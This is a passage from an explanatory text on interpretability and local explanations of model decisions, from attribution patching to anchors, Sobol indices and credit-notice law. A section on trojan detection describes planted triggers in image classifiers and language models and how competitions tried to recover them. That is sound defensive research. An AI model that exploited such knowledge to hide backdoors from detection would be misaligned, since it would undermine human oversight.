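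Kramár and colleagues found that saturated attention like this was a common reason attribution patching missed components. To fix this, they recompute the softmax with the patched value and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. For the lender's head, this gives exactly 2.2, because everything after the softmax is linear.

Kramár and colleagues also found components whose direct effect on the output was nearly cancelled by their indirect effect through later layers. If the two effects are +1.00 and −0.90, the total is 0.10, but overstating the indirect effect by a tenth gives an estimate of 0.01. To disrupt the cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. Of the three missed components whose estimates improved most, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The method with both corrections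 is called AtP*. They then patch random groups of the components that it ranks as unimportant, which puts a statistical limit on what it could still have missed.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, later sought a more general correction by adding a term for curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. They divide the size of this term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. When the patch is large, they split it into several steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at each.

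| Method | Estimated change in the lender's score |
| --- | --- |
| Attribution patching | +0.002 |
| With curvature, one step | +0.02 |
| With curvature, five steps | +1.89 |
| With the softmax recomputed | +2.20 |
| Activation patching (true effect) | +2.20 |

The reliability score for this head is 10, so Zhang and Wang's method would flag it even though a single correction barely helps. There is no such warning for the tabular lender, because its score is exactly linear around the refused applicant and has no curvature to detect. A softmax is never completely flat, so changes in its slope still show some trace of the switch.

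On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82 per cent. Zhang and Wang also argue that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component. For neurons in the feed-forward layers of three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This seems to conflict with Kramár and colleagues, who got most of their improvement from fixing the softmax alone, but they studied the values that feed directly into attention scores, where a local correction is most likely to work.

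### Redundancy inside attention

Recomputing the softmax after removing one score can still miss that position's influence when another position carries the same information. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three positions that have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Removing either of the first two scores shifts its weight to the other and leaves the output at 1, but removing both changes the output.

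The gradient is zero here as well, because raising one attention score takes weight from an identical value. Because of this redundancy, activation patching on one score also has no effect on the output. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) summarises the problem as saturation, but that doesn't explain this example, where neither weight is close to 0 or 1.

Edin and colleagues' solution is to divide the scores by 2 before calculating the slope, which spreads some weight to positions with different values. If the three scores are 5, 5 and 0, the slope for each of the first two rises from 0.0017 to 0.0095. They found redundant attention in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and data set. The count also depends on thresholds they chose, such as how similar two contributions must be. They acknowledge that the joint effect is the right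 one to estimate only if the change the user has in mind would alter the redundant scores together.

### Components that compensate

Some components change what they do after another is removed, whereas the duplicate value in the attention example was there all along. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this change in a 7-billion-parameter model that completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a baseball player played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for an unrelated prompt. A later attention layer then often contributed more to the correct answer, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that answer's logit, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the drop in the logit.

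Earlier researchers had seen backup heads in GPT-2 and suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found similar backup behavior in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers and used general text. They compared a head's direct effect (the amount its own output adds to the correct token's logit) with the fall in that logit when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. This repair occurred for heads in the later layers of several models, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30 per cent of the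 repair came from normalisation, a step that rescales the running total to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left.

Compensation resembles redundancy in that removing one component has little effect. But a loan's guarantor stays the same when the collateral disappears, whereas a backup component changes its output when another component is removed. Researchers can observe this change by recording the later components before and after the removal, which is impossible with a black box. A small total effect correctly predicts what happens when an attention head is removed, but researchers who want to know what the head was doing in the intact model learn little from it.

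Exact activation patching can also rank the same heads very differently depending on which run is patched. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tested the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts in which the model must choose the correct one of two names to complete a sentence. They measured the gap between the two names' logits. Putting one head's original value into the reference run raised the gap by 2.575, the largest increase for any head. Replacing the same head's value in the original run lowered the gap by only 0.294. Four backup heads that ranked between 4th and 12th by the first measurement ranked between 15th and 128th by the second.

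Three of these four heads had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were present, so compensation by the main heads doesn't explain their low effects. It does explain the low effect of a different backup head, which rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the main heads were removed. A low effect in activation patching therefore doesn't show which other components, if any, are compensating. Testing every pair of heads would take 10,296 runs per prompt, and testing every larger group quickly becomes impossible as group size grows.

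Even the direction of an effect can depend on the rest of the model. Removing the 118 heads outside the known circuit for this task lowered the gap by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was missing. Similarly, the lender's x3 and x4 have no effect on one scorecard and a large effect on the other.

Some components oppose each other even when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compares what successive layers add to the running total over about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both layers add vectors of the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution,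 the next layer adjusted its correction to match. GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show this pattern, so the two kinds of compensation probably have different causes.

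## How can influential factors outside the region be found?

Most analysts can't open a model and compare its parts before and after a change, as researchers do with language models. But sending inputs and reading outputs is enough to look well beyond the region that an explanation sampled. The cheapest search moves one feature of one case across its whole range. More expensive searches vary every feature at once, map the region in which an explanation holds, or generate inputs that nobody thought to try. (R-LOCO, which averages over similar decisions, can also detect a switch, and so can boundary-centred sampling if the switch happens to be the nearest part of the boundary.)

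### Sweeping one feature

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. To draw one, an analyst takes a single case, replaces one feature with a series of values, leaves the other features alone and plots the output. An older technique, partial dependence, plots the average of these curves over all N people in the data:

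PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) Σ f(v, the other features of person i)

Here v is the value given to feature j, and the sum runs over the people i. The applicant whom the two-scorecard lender refused has six features, so sweeping each one across ten evenly spaced values takes 60 queries. The table compares the applicant's curves with the averages for the evenly spread population.

| Feature | Refused applicant's score over the range | Average score over the range |
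| --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | rises from −1.4 to 0.6 | rises from −0.5 to 0.5 |
| x2 | rises from −1.5 to 0.5 | rises from −0.5 to 0.5 |
| x3 | −0.9 throughout | rises from −0.5 to 0.5 |
| x4 | −0.9 throughout | rises from −0.5 to 0.5 |
| x5 | −0.9 throughout | 0 throughout |
| x6 | −0.9 below 0, then 1.3 | 0 throughout |

The applicant's curve for x6 jumps by 2.2, but the average curve is as flat as the one for x5, which the lender never uses, because upward and downward jumps cancel in the average. The scores of about 40 per cent of applicants would jump up or down by more than a point at x6 = 0. Accumulated local effects, a later technique that averages small changes among realistic inputs, would also give a flat curve for x6, because it averages the same jumps.

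Goldstein and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a model trained on 1,000 artificial cases. In the data-generating process, each unit increase in x2 lowers the outcome by 5 when x3 is negative and raises it by 5 otherwise. The partial dependence curve for x2 is nearly flat, while the individual curves form one rising group and one falling group.

They found a milder version in a random forest that predicted house prices in Boston. On average, the age of the homes in a district barely affected the predicted price. The individual curves were all roughly flat up to an age of about 60, then rose for some districts and fell for others, with differences of up to 14 per cent of the price range. Colouring the curves by number of rooms suggested why. Predicted prices tended to rise with age in districts whose homes had more rooms than the median, and to fall in the rest. An analyst could find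 the lender's switch the same way, by colouring the curves for x1 by x6. The curves have a slope of 1 for people with a negative x6 and are flat for everyone else. Colouring them needs no further queries.

Testing ten values of x6 places the applicant's jump between −0.11 and 0.11. Five more queries, each halving that interval, narrow it to a width of 0.007.

A first round of sweeps still shows no effect for x3 and x4. It does show that x6 affects the decision, so the analyst can set x6 to 0 and sweep again, using another 60 queries. The second round shows that, with x6 at 0, the applicant would lose the approval if x3 fell to −0.7 or x4 fell to −0.6. For an applicant with both a guarantor and collateral, every curve in the first round is flat, so the analyst has no obvious feature to change before a second round.

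### Sensitivity across all inputs

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the features together and divides up the variance of the output. According to *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020), researchers in the field currently consider variance-based indices the recommended practice. Sobol's method gives each feature two numbers:

first-order index = Var( E[y | xᵢ] ) / Var(y)

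total index = E[ Var( y | all features except xᵢ ) ] / Var(y)

The first-order index measures how much the average output y varies with xᵢ alone. The total index measures how much uncertainty about y remains when all the other inputs are known, so it also includes all of xᵢ's interactions with them.

The variance of the lender's score is 2/3. Given x1, the average score is x1/2, which has a variance of 1/12, so the first-order index of x1 is 1/8. The first-order index of x6 is 0, because both scorecards average 0. The total index of x6 is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when the other features are fixed. The score then takes one of two values with equal probability, and its variance is a quarter of the squared gap between those values. The squared gap averages 4/3, so the remaining variance averages 1/3 and the total index of x6 is 1/2.

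| Feature | First-order index | Share from interactions | Total index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1, x2, x3, x4 (each) | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| x5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x6 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The total index ranks the switch first. When the features are independent, the first-order index is the variance of the partial dependence curve divided by the variance of the output, so it misses the switch for the same reason that partial dependence does. The total indices add up to 1.5. As *Sensitivity analysis-guided model reduction of a mathematical model of pembrolizumab therapy* (2025) explains, they add up to exactly 1 only if the model is purely additive, so a larger sum means that some features interact.

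That paper also notes that computing every index, including one for each combination of features, takes 2ⁿ integrals for n features. That is 64 for the lender and about 10³⁰ for a model with 100 features. Computing only the total indices takes much less computation. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) estimates them with the Jansen method, which compares pairs of inputs that differ only in xᵢ. The total index is half the average squared difference between the two outputs, divided by the variance of the output. With 1,000 base inputs and one altered copy of each per feature, this takes 7,000 queries for the lender and 101,000 for a model with 100 features.

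The result depends on the population, as it does for SHAP. If only 5 per cent of people have x6 at 0 or above, the total index of x6 falls from 0.5 to 0.095, and if only one person in 1,000 does, it falls to 0.002. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) calls a factor non-influential when its total index is close to zero. That rule is sensible for studying the overall spread of scores, but applying it here would discard a feature that could still add 2.2 points to the refused applicant's score.

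### Explanations with a stated range

Several methods work at a scale between Sobol indices, which describe a population, and sweeps, which describe a single case. They do this by attaching a region to each explanation. The best known, from Ribeiro and colleagues, produces if-then rules called anchors.

Their search begins with an empty rule, which covers everyone, and adds one condition at a time. At each step, it samples inputs that satisfy the candidate rules, concentrating on the candidates that are hardest to rank, and keeps the ten with the highest precision. Among the rules that reach the required precision, it returns the one with the widest coverage. These are some candidates for the refused applicant:

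| Rule for "refuse" | Precision | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no conditions | 50% | 100% |
| x6 below 0 | 50% | 50% |
| x1 at most 0 | 62.5% | 50% |
| x1 and x2 at most 0 | 75% | 25% |
| x1 at most 0, x6 below 0 | 75% | 25% |
| x1 and x2 at most 0, x6 below 0 | 100% | 12.5% |

The condition on x6 adds precision only when the rule also limits x1 or x2, so a search that kept a single rule at each step would start with a different condition.

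If only 5 per cent of the population is on the second scorecard, the rule without x6 passes the usual threshold. The search prefers rules with higher coverage, and adding x6 would reduce coverage from 25 to 23.75 per cent, so it returns the rule without x6. The default software would also leave out x6, but for a different reason. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), it looks for the shortest rule because coverage can be computationally demanding to calculate. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent would force x6 into the rule, but the rule would then be narrower. *ReasonX* (2026) reports that stricter thresholds made anchors longer and less general across 100 test cases.

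Coverage can be very low. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users who applied anchors to new cases from three data sets and three kinds of model. The anchors were right 93 to 100 per cent of the time, but each applied on average to 1 to 29 per cent of cases. One anchor for a prediction near the decision boundary needed nine conditions.

Knowing the range over which an explanation holds changes how people use it. In a study with 26 students, participants who had seen one anchor for an income model chose to predict its output in 43 per cent of new cases and were right every time. Those who had seen one LIME explanation made predictions in 89 per cent of cases, and 68 per cent of those predictions were right.

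#### Regions for surrogates

*Understanding surrogate explanations* treats coverage as a property of a surrogate, alongside fidelity and complexity, because a surrogate that is accurate only in a small region applies to few inputs. In one experiment on the half-moons data, a coefficient changed from positive to negative as the radius shrank. The researchers refitted the surrogate 500 times at each radius to distinguish such changes from sampling noise.

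A method can also choose the region based on the model's behaviour. *MASALA* (Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues) plots the model's predictions against each feature and divides each plot into stretches where the relationship is roughly linear. It then fits the surrogate to the records that fall in the same stretch as the explained input on every feature. This avoids setting a bandwidth, but it would probably miss the lender's switch. Plotted against x6, the scores average 0 and have the same spread on both sides of x6 = 0, so the plot shows no change that would lead the method to put a border there.

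*Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2023) looks for the largest box of feature values around a case that leaves the prediction unchanged. In its example, a 22-year-old asks for a loan of €4,000 and the model rates her as a moderate risk. If only one feature changes, her age can be anything from 19 to 75, or the loan anything from €2,127 to €8,424, without altering the rating. If all the features may change together, the box narrows to ages 19 to 22 and loans of €4,000 to €5,389. The box includes every loan purpose in the data, which suggests that purpose has no effect near this case.

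For the refused applicant, the same two kinds of range are:

| Feature | Range for "refuse" if only this feature changes | Range in the largest box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | −1 to 0.4 | −1 to 0 |
| x2 | −1 to 0.5 | −1 to 0 |
| x3, x4, x5 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| x6 | −1 to just below 0 | −1 to just below 0 |

A correct box, like a perfect anchor, must stop at the switch. Whether software finds the correct box depends on how many inputs it tries. In the benchmark, three search methods averaged only 184 queries when they relied on the training data, but their boxes sometimes contained inputs with other predictions. Checking and adjusting the boxes with new samples improved them but took about 57,000 extra queries per box.

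#### How a guarantee region is built

With many features, a random sample leaves so much empty space that a box drawn around the points where a surrogate is accurate almost always contains inaccurate ones too. In *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez therefore build the box from smaller ones:

1. For each feature separately, find the interval over which the surrogate stays accurate while the other features keep their original values.
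2. Combine the features into groups. Inside the limits found so far, sample inputs until 100 of them are accurate, and find a large box that contains the explained input and none of the inaccurate ones.
3. Test the box on new random inputs. If even one is inaccurate, add it to the list of inputs to exclude and repeat step 2.
4. Continue merging groups, adding one feature at a time, until the box covers all the features.

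If less than 99 per cent of a box were accurate, the chance that m random inputs all passed the test in step 3 would be below 0.99ᵐ, which drops under 1 per cent at m = 459. The algorithm runs many tests, so it makes each one stricter to keep the overall chance of error at 1 per cent.

For the refused applicant, step 1 is a set of sweeps, and it already stops the interval for x6 at 0. The merging steps matter for redundant features and combinations of features, whose effects appear only when several features change together.

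To test whether the boxes reveal omissions, the researchers gave a surrogate a weight of zero for an important feature, then compared it with one random forest that ignored the feature and another that used it. On all five data sets, the box was much shorter along that feature when the forest used it. They chose cases where the surrogate was wrong over more than 30 per cent of the feature's range, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the method finds subtler omissions. One box was also short along the feature for a forest that ignored it. A short side may therefore mean only that the search stopped early, although a long side is good evidence that the explanation holds.

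For linear surrogates, the average number of queries rose from 16,000 with 4 features to 245,000 with 30. Finding the largest possible box is far harder. Havasi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of queries must grow at least as fast as the number of ways to choose half the features, which is 252 for 10 features and about 155 million for 30.

Such tools remain uncommon. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) finds that methods for certifying explanations barely exist, although those for certifying predictions are mature.

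### Generating inputs nobody thought to include

All these searches cover only features that the analyst has already listed. An image classifier may react to an object that appears in none of the test images. Deleting parts of those images can't reveal this reaction, just as LIME can't give weight to a word that isn't in the text.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether interpretability tools help people find such factors. They used an image classifier with 12 deliberately planted flaws, in each of which a particular trigger caused a wrong label. Because they knew the triggers, they could mark people's answers as right or wrong. There were four triggers of each of three kinds:

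- a small patch, such as a smiley face, pasted into the image
- a style applied to the whole image, such as the texture of jaguar fur
- an ordinary object in the scene, such as a fork, which made the network more likely to answer "cicada"

They first tested 16 attribution methods on an easy version of the task, with images that already contained a patch. The methods only had to highlight the patch, but most struggled to do better than a simple edge detector.

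They then tried nine synthesis methods, which need no images containing the trigger. These methods start from a label such as "cicada" and generate or search for pictures that push the network towards it. A thousand people took part, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one method, and the tenth saw all of them. For each flaw, participants picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. With the best single method, participants were right 49 per cent of the time. The group that saw all nine sets of pictures did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. No method worked in general for the style triggers.

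The test was easier than a real search in two ways. The methods started from the label that the flaw produced, whereas an analyst who suspected nothing would have had to examine 1,000 labels. Planted flaws also tend to be unusually strong associations, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge.

A competition the next year produced better results. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report a new record on the original 12 flaws, though style triggers remained hard to find. The competition also included four new flaws with secret triggers, all ordinary objects. Across the five entries, 15 of the 20 guesses were correct, and two entries identified all four triggers. Both compared the flawed network with a clean one, which someone investigating a company's only model wouldn't have.

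In language models, finding some input that produces a behaviour is easier than finding the specific input an investigator is looking for. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), an analysis of a 2023 competition, found that entrants could often construct text that set off a planted behaviour but rarely recovered the intended trigger. The models also responded to triggers nobody had planted.

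Flaws can also arise without anyone planting them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which concludes a multi-year US intelligence research programme, describes models that learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. It reports that some methods for detecting planted flaws also help to find these shortcuts.

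### What a finite search can't exclude

The number of queries grows quickly with the number of features that change together. The table shows the number of queries for one case, with ten values per feature.

| Features changed together | Lender (6 features) | Model with 100 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one | 60 | 1,000 |
| two | 1,500 | 495,000 |
| three | 20,000 | 161.7 million |
| all | 1 million | 10¹⁰⁰ |

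At 1,000 queries a second, the sweep of triples for 100 features would take about 45 hours, and that is for a single applicant.

Even a complete grid has gaps. Suppose the lender also approves everyone whose x6 is between −0.302 and −0.300. None of the ten values in the sweep falls in that interval, which makes up 0.1 per cent of the range. Random values do better, but not with certainty. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that if a share F of a region clearly violates an explanation, the chance that Q random queries all miss it is at most

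e^(−Q · F)

The chance of missing this interval is at most 37 per cent with 1,000 queries and 0.7 per cent with 5,000. More queries reduce the chance of a miss but never to zero, and for very rare conditions no realistic number of queries would help. If an exception applied only to one exact combination of 40 yes/no answers, a random query would have about a 1 in 1.1 trillion chance of finding it.

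Assumptions about the model can rule out or limit changes in the score between tested values. If the score never falls as a feature rises, the analyst only needs to test the two ends of the feature's range. Equal scores there mean that the feature has no effect on this applicant while the other features stay fixed. If the score could change by at most 1 point per unit of x6 and was the same at all ten tested values, it could differ by no more than 0.11 points between them.

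Assuming a limit on how many features interact at once saves even more queries. The lender's score is a sum of terms that each involve at most two features, such as x1 and the switch. An analyst who knew this could work out the score for all one million combinations on the grid from the 1,500 queries for pairs, provided the applicant's own values were on the grid. The analyst can't establish any of these assumptions from the queries alone, and so needs some knowledge of how the model was built.

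Access to the model's internals can supply that knowledge. For instance, if the lender's model is a decision tree, the switch is visible in its first split. Exact methods exist for trees and some small neural networks, but Dhurandhar and colleagues note that using them to certify ordinary explanations is hard to scale.

For larger networks, Reese and colleagues compare two approaches to detecting planted flaws. Statistical analysis of a network's weights is fast and needs no inputs, but it works best on small models with known examples for comparison and is much less effective on large ones. Reconstructing the trigger was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's tests, though it takes far more computation. Neither solves the problem for large language models, which have too many possible inputs to search and whose triggers may be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation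 instead of a particular word.

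## When does an omitted factor make an explanation misleading?

Readers who only want to know what happens close to one input don't need any of these searches. Developers of local methods offer only that information, so defenders of the methods can say that an explanation should leave out a factor that affects decisions only far from the input.

A proof by Bilodeau and colleagues supports this defence by showing that, for small enough changes, gradients can be used to determine without error whether a feature affects the output. A method that also draws on distant inputs can do this less accurately. For example, SHAP gave x3 a positive value for the applicant whom the two-scorecard lender refused, although no change in x3 alone would affect that applicant's score. Everyday explanations are incomplete too, and Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) note in *Explaining Explanations in AI*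 that people who ask why something happened rarely expect the complete cause.

Whether an omission misleads therefore depends on how the reader uses the explanation. Suppose the refused applicant gets a correct local explanation, with slopes of 1 for x1 and x2 and 0 for everything else. The table compares conclusions a reader might draw from it with the lender's rules.

| Use | Question about the refused applicant | Conclusion from the slopes | Answer from the lender's rules |
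| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describing small changes | What would raising x6 by 0.1 do? | Nothing | Nothing |
| Giving reasons | What produced the refusal? | x1 and x2 | x1 and x2, on a scorecard selected by x6 |
| Advising on changes | What is the smallest change to one feature that leads to approval? | Raise x1 or x2 by just over 0.9 | Raise x6 by 0.8 |
| Detecting discrimination | Would the lender also refuse an identical person with x6 = 0.8? | Yes | No, that person scores 1.3 |
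| Approving the system | Does x1 + x2 predict the lender's decisions? | Yes | Only when x6 is below 0 |

The defence holds for small changes if the reader knows how small they must be. The refused applicant can raise x6 by anything less than 0.8 without affecting the score. For an applicant with x6 = −0.01, a rise of 0.01 switches scorecards, but the two applicants' explanations show the same slopes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that some range is small enough, but the reader may not know how wide it is.

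### Reasons and advice

Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on philosophy and psychology to argue that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Whether x6 belongs in the answer depends on that comparison. When a refused applicant asks why the lender approved someone else, the answer is x1 if that person has the same x6 but an x1 of 0.5, and x6 if that person has the same x1 to x4 but an x6 of 0.2. "Your x1 and x2 were too low" is a true reason for the refusal, but it won't help an applicant who wants to know why a friend with the same finances got the loan.

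When an explanation is used for advice, omitting x6 matters less if the applicant can't change it. If x6 recorded something fixed, such as place of birth, raising x1 and x2 would be the only route to approval, and the slopes would describe that route correctly. If x6 can change, following the slopes may take more effort than necessary or fail, as in the first lender example, where the applicant could clear the whole debt and still be refused.

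A switch that changes by itself can also undo good advice. Suppose x6 measures length of credit history, and another applicant matches the refused one except that x3 is −0.6 and x4 is −0.7. This person spends a year raising x1 and x2 to 0.1 each, which would be enough on the first scorecard. If x6 passes 0 during that year, the lender ignores the improvement and refuses again, with a score of −1.3.

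### Reading zero as "no effect" in cancer trials

The same mistake can affect decisions about who takes part in medical research. In *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, Liu and colleagues (2021) used the health records of 61,094 people with advanced lung cancer to imitate completed drug trials under different eligibility rules. They measured the hazard ratio, which compares the death rate on the tested treatment with the rate on the alternative, so a lower number favours the tested treatment. They then calculated a Shapley value, the quantity behind SHAP, for each rule. As *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains, this value is the average effect on the hazard ratio of adding that rule, across all combinations of the other rules.

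According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the study took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule made no difference to survival. They object that, by their theorem, such a conclusion isn't guaranteed to beat random guessing. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies a rule or doesn't. But the inference can still fail. Suppose the hazard ratio is 0.80 with neither of two rules, 0.70 with either one alone, and 0.80 with both. Adding a rule lowers the ratio by 0.10 if the other is absent and raises it by 0.10 if the other is present, so both rules get a Shapley value of zero. A researcher who dropped both as irrelevant would get a ratio of 0.80 instead of the better 0.70 from keeping one.

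Liu and colleagues also tested broader sets of rules directly. The number of eligible patients more than doubled on average, and the hazard ratio fell by an average of 0.05. This is evidence for the combinations they tested, however one interprets the individual zeros, but it doesn't show that a rule with a value near zero would have no effect in a trial that kept a different set. *Data-driven trial design* takes the same approach to asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). It keeps only rules with Shapley values below zero, ten for asthma and nine for COPD, then checks the selected set as a whole. The estimated treatment effects changed by less than 10 per cent from the original trials.

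### Discrimination and approval for use

Suppose x6 is negative for every member of one ethnic group and positive for every member of another. The lender would have approved the refused applicant if they had belonged to the other group, yet the slope for x6 is zero for everyone. Approval rates wouldn't reveal the problem either, because each scorecard approves half of the evenly spread population. But half of all applicants would get the opposite decision if x6 alone changed sign. If the lender deducted 1.1 points on the second scorecard, the approval rates would be 50 and 10 per cent. The gap would then be visible from the decisions alone, but the slopes would be unchanged.

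This can happen even if the lender doesn't record ethnicity. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that removing a protected attribute is often not enough, because other features can act as substitutes for it. The choice of scorecard may also differ by group, as it did in the Federal Reserve's credit-scoring tables. To rule out discrimination, an investigator therefore has to test changes large enough to move people between scorecards and check who is assigned to each.

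Approving a system requires even broader evidence. Suppose only 1 per cent of applicants have x6 at 0 or above, and a reviewer reads 30 randomly chosen explanations before approving the lender's model. There is a 74 per cent chance that all 30 describe the first scorecard. If a million people then apply, about 10,000 of them go to the second scorecard, and about 5,000 get the opposite decision to the one x1 + x2 predicts. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that local explanations provide no evidence that a model is acceptable overall. Günther and colleagues accept that the stakes are lower for engineers looking for bugs.

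### Would stating the range be enough?

Mittelstadt and colleagues would keep local approximations but want anyone who offers one to say where it is valid. They compare these approximations with scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which works well for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers can rely on it because they know its limits.

Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow a distinction from Hesse, who wrote about models in science. Some properties of a model match the thing it represents, some don't, and for others nobody knows. To trust an approximation, a person has to know which are which. The refused applicant sees only a list of slopes, and can't tell that the slope for x1 holds for every applicant on the first scorecard while the zero slope for x6 fails as soon as x6 reaches 0. Mittelstadt and colleagues call an approximation "at worst misleading"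 when its recipient doesn't understand its limits. They recommend telling affected people what range it covers and the reason for choosing it.

The choice of range needs justifying because it can change the explanation. In an appendix, Wachter and colleagues fit straight lines to a single curve around the same point, using ranges of different widths. The lines differ greatly in steepness and even in direction. Each is calculated correctly, but a layperson given only one would have no reason to suspect that the others existed.

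Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that users can learn these limits, or read them next to the explanation, if they are experts who know where an approximation breaks down or technicians with a clearly tested task. They doubt that this works for people who are subject to the decisions.

Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with students provides some evidence that a stated range helps. Readers of an anchor, a rule that says when it applies, predicted about 43 per cent of all new cases correctly and made no prediction for the rest, while readers of a LIME explanation got about 61 per cent right and 28 per cent wrong. The anchor is therefore the better guide only if a wrong prediction does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right one does good, as it often would in lending or medicine. The experiment was small, though, and anchors differ from LIME in more than their stated range, since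 a rule may also be easier to apply than a list of weights.

Evidence from clinicians is mixed. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which an expert group convened by the UK's medicines regulator examined models that predicted heart attacks from 22 variables, using data on 10,000 synthetic patients. The group included healthcare professionals, regulators and data scientists. LIME supplied the local explanations, and the group received a short tutorial on reading the results. In a separate pilot study, local explanations increased clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy overall, but they also relied too heavily on the AI's suggestions. The group recommends training.

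The gain in accuracy is a point in favour of local explanations. The gain in trust is harder to interpret, because an explanation that omitted an important factor could raise trust just as much. Overreliance on models like those in the workshops could also be harmful. When the neural network flagged a patient as high-risk, it was right only 43 per cent of the time, so a clinician who accepted every flag would be wrong about most of the flagged patients.

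Training and warnings also don't supply the information an explanation omits. A note that the explanation covers x6 only from −1.17 to −0.43 would stop the refused applicant from concluding that x6 never matters, but the applicant still wouldn't know that raising x6 to 0 leads to approval. The lender may have little interest in adding that information. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that whoever supplies an explanation can choose one that discourages people from questioning the decision.

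### What the law asks for

#### United States

Regulation B requires US lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, requires those reasons to describe factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The lender must therefore disclose the factors behind the decision rather than how small changes in the applicant's data would affect it.

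It is less clear whether the refused applicant's notice would have to mention x6. The interpretation suggests comparing the points an applicant earned for each factor with the average among all applicants, or among those who just passed. Either way, the applicant falls short by 0.5 on x1 and 0.4 on x2. The switch earns no points, so this method can't select it. A lender that used SHAP with the whole population as its baseline would list x6 first, at −0.55. The interpretation allows other methods if their results are substantially similar, but these two notices would list different reasons first.

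Other passages give reasons both for and against disclosing x6. With a credit-scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors that the system actually scored, which favours leaving x6 out. But the lender may not exclude any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, and if it refuses people automatically because of one factor, such as a past bankruptcy, it must disclose that factor. A lender that refused everyone with a negative x6 would therefore have to disclose this, but a lender that moves them to a different scorecard may not have to.

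#### European Union

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The assessment company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

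The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But in a case like hers, a national court could accept a statement of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

For the refused applicant, the procedure includes using x6 to choose a scorecard, so a list of slopes for one scorecard would omit part of the procedure. An explanation that describes the effect of changes would also have to cover changes large enough to reverse the refusal. The ruling therefore requires an explanation of the rule applied, which could be given by describing the effect of larger changes. It doesn't require local sensitivity as such.

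Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This wording also concerns the rule applied more than local sensitivity, and the choice of scorecard could well count as a main element. The right covers decisions that rely on most types of high-risk system. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for assessing creditworthiness are high-risk.

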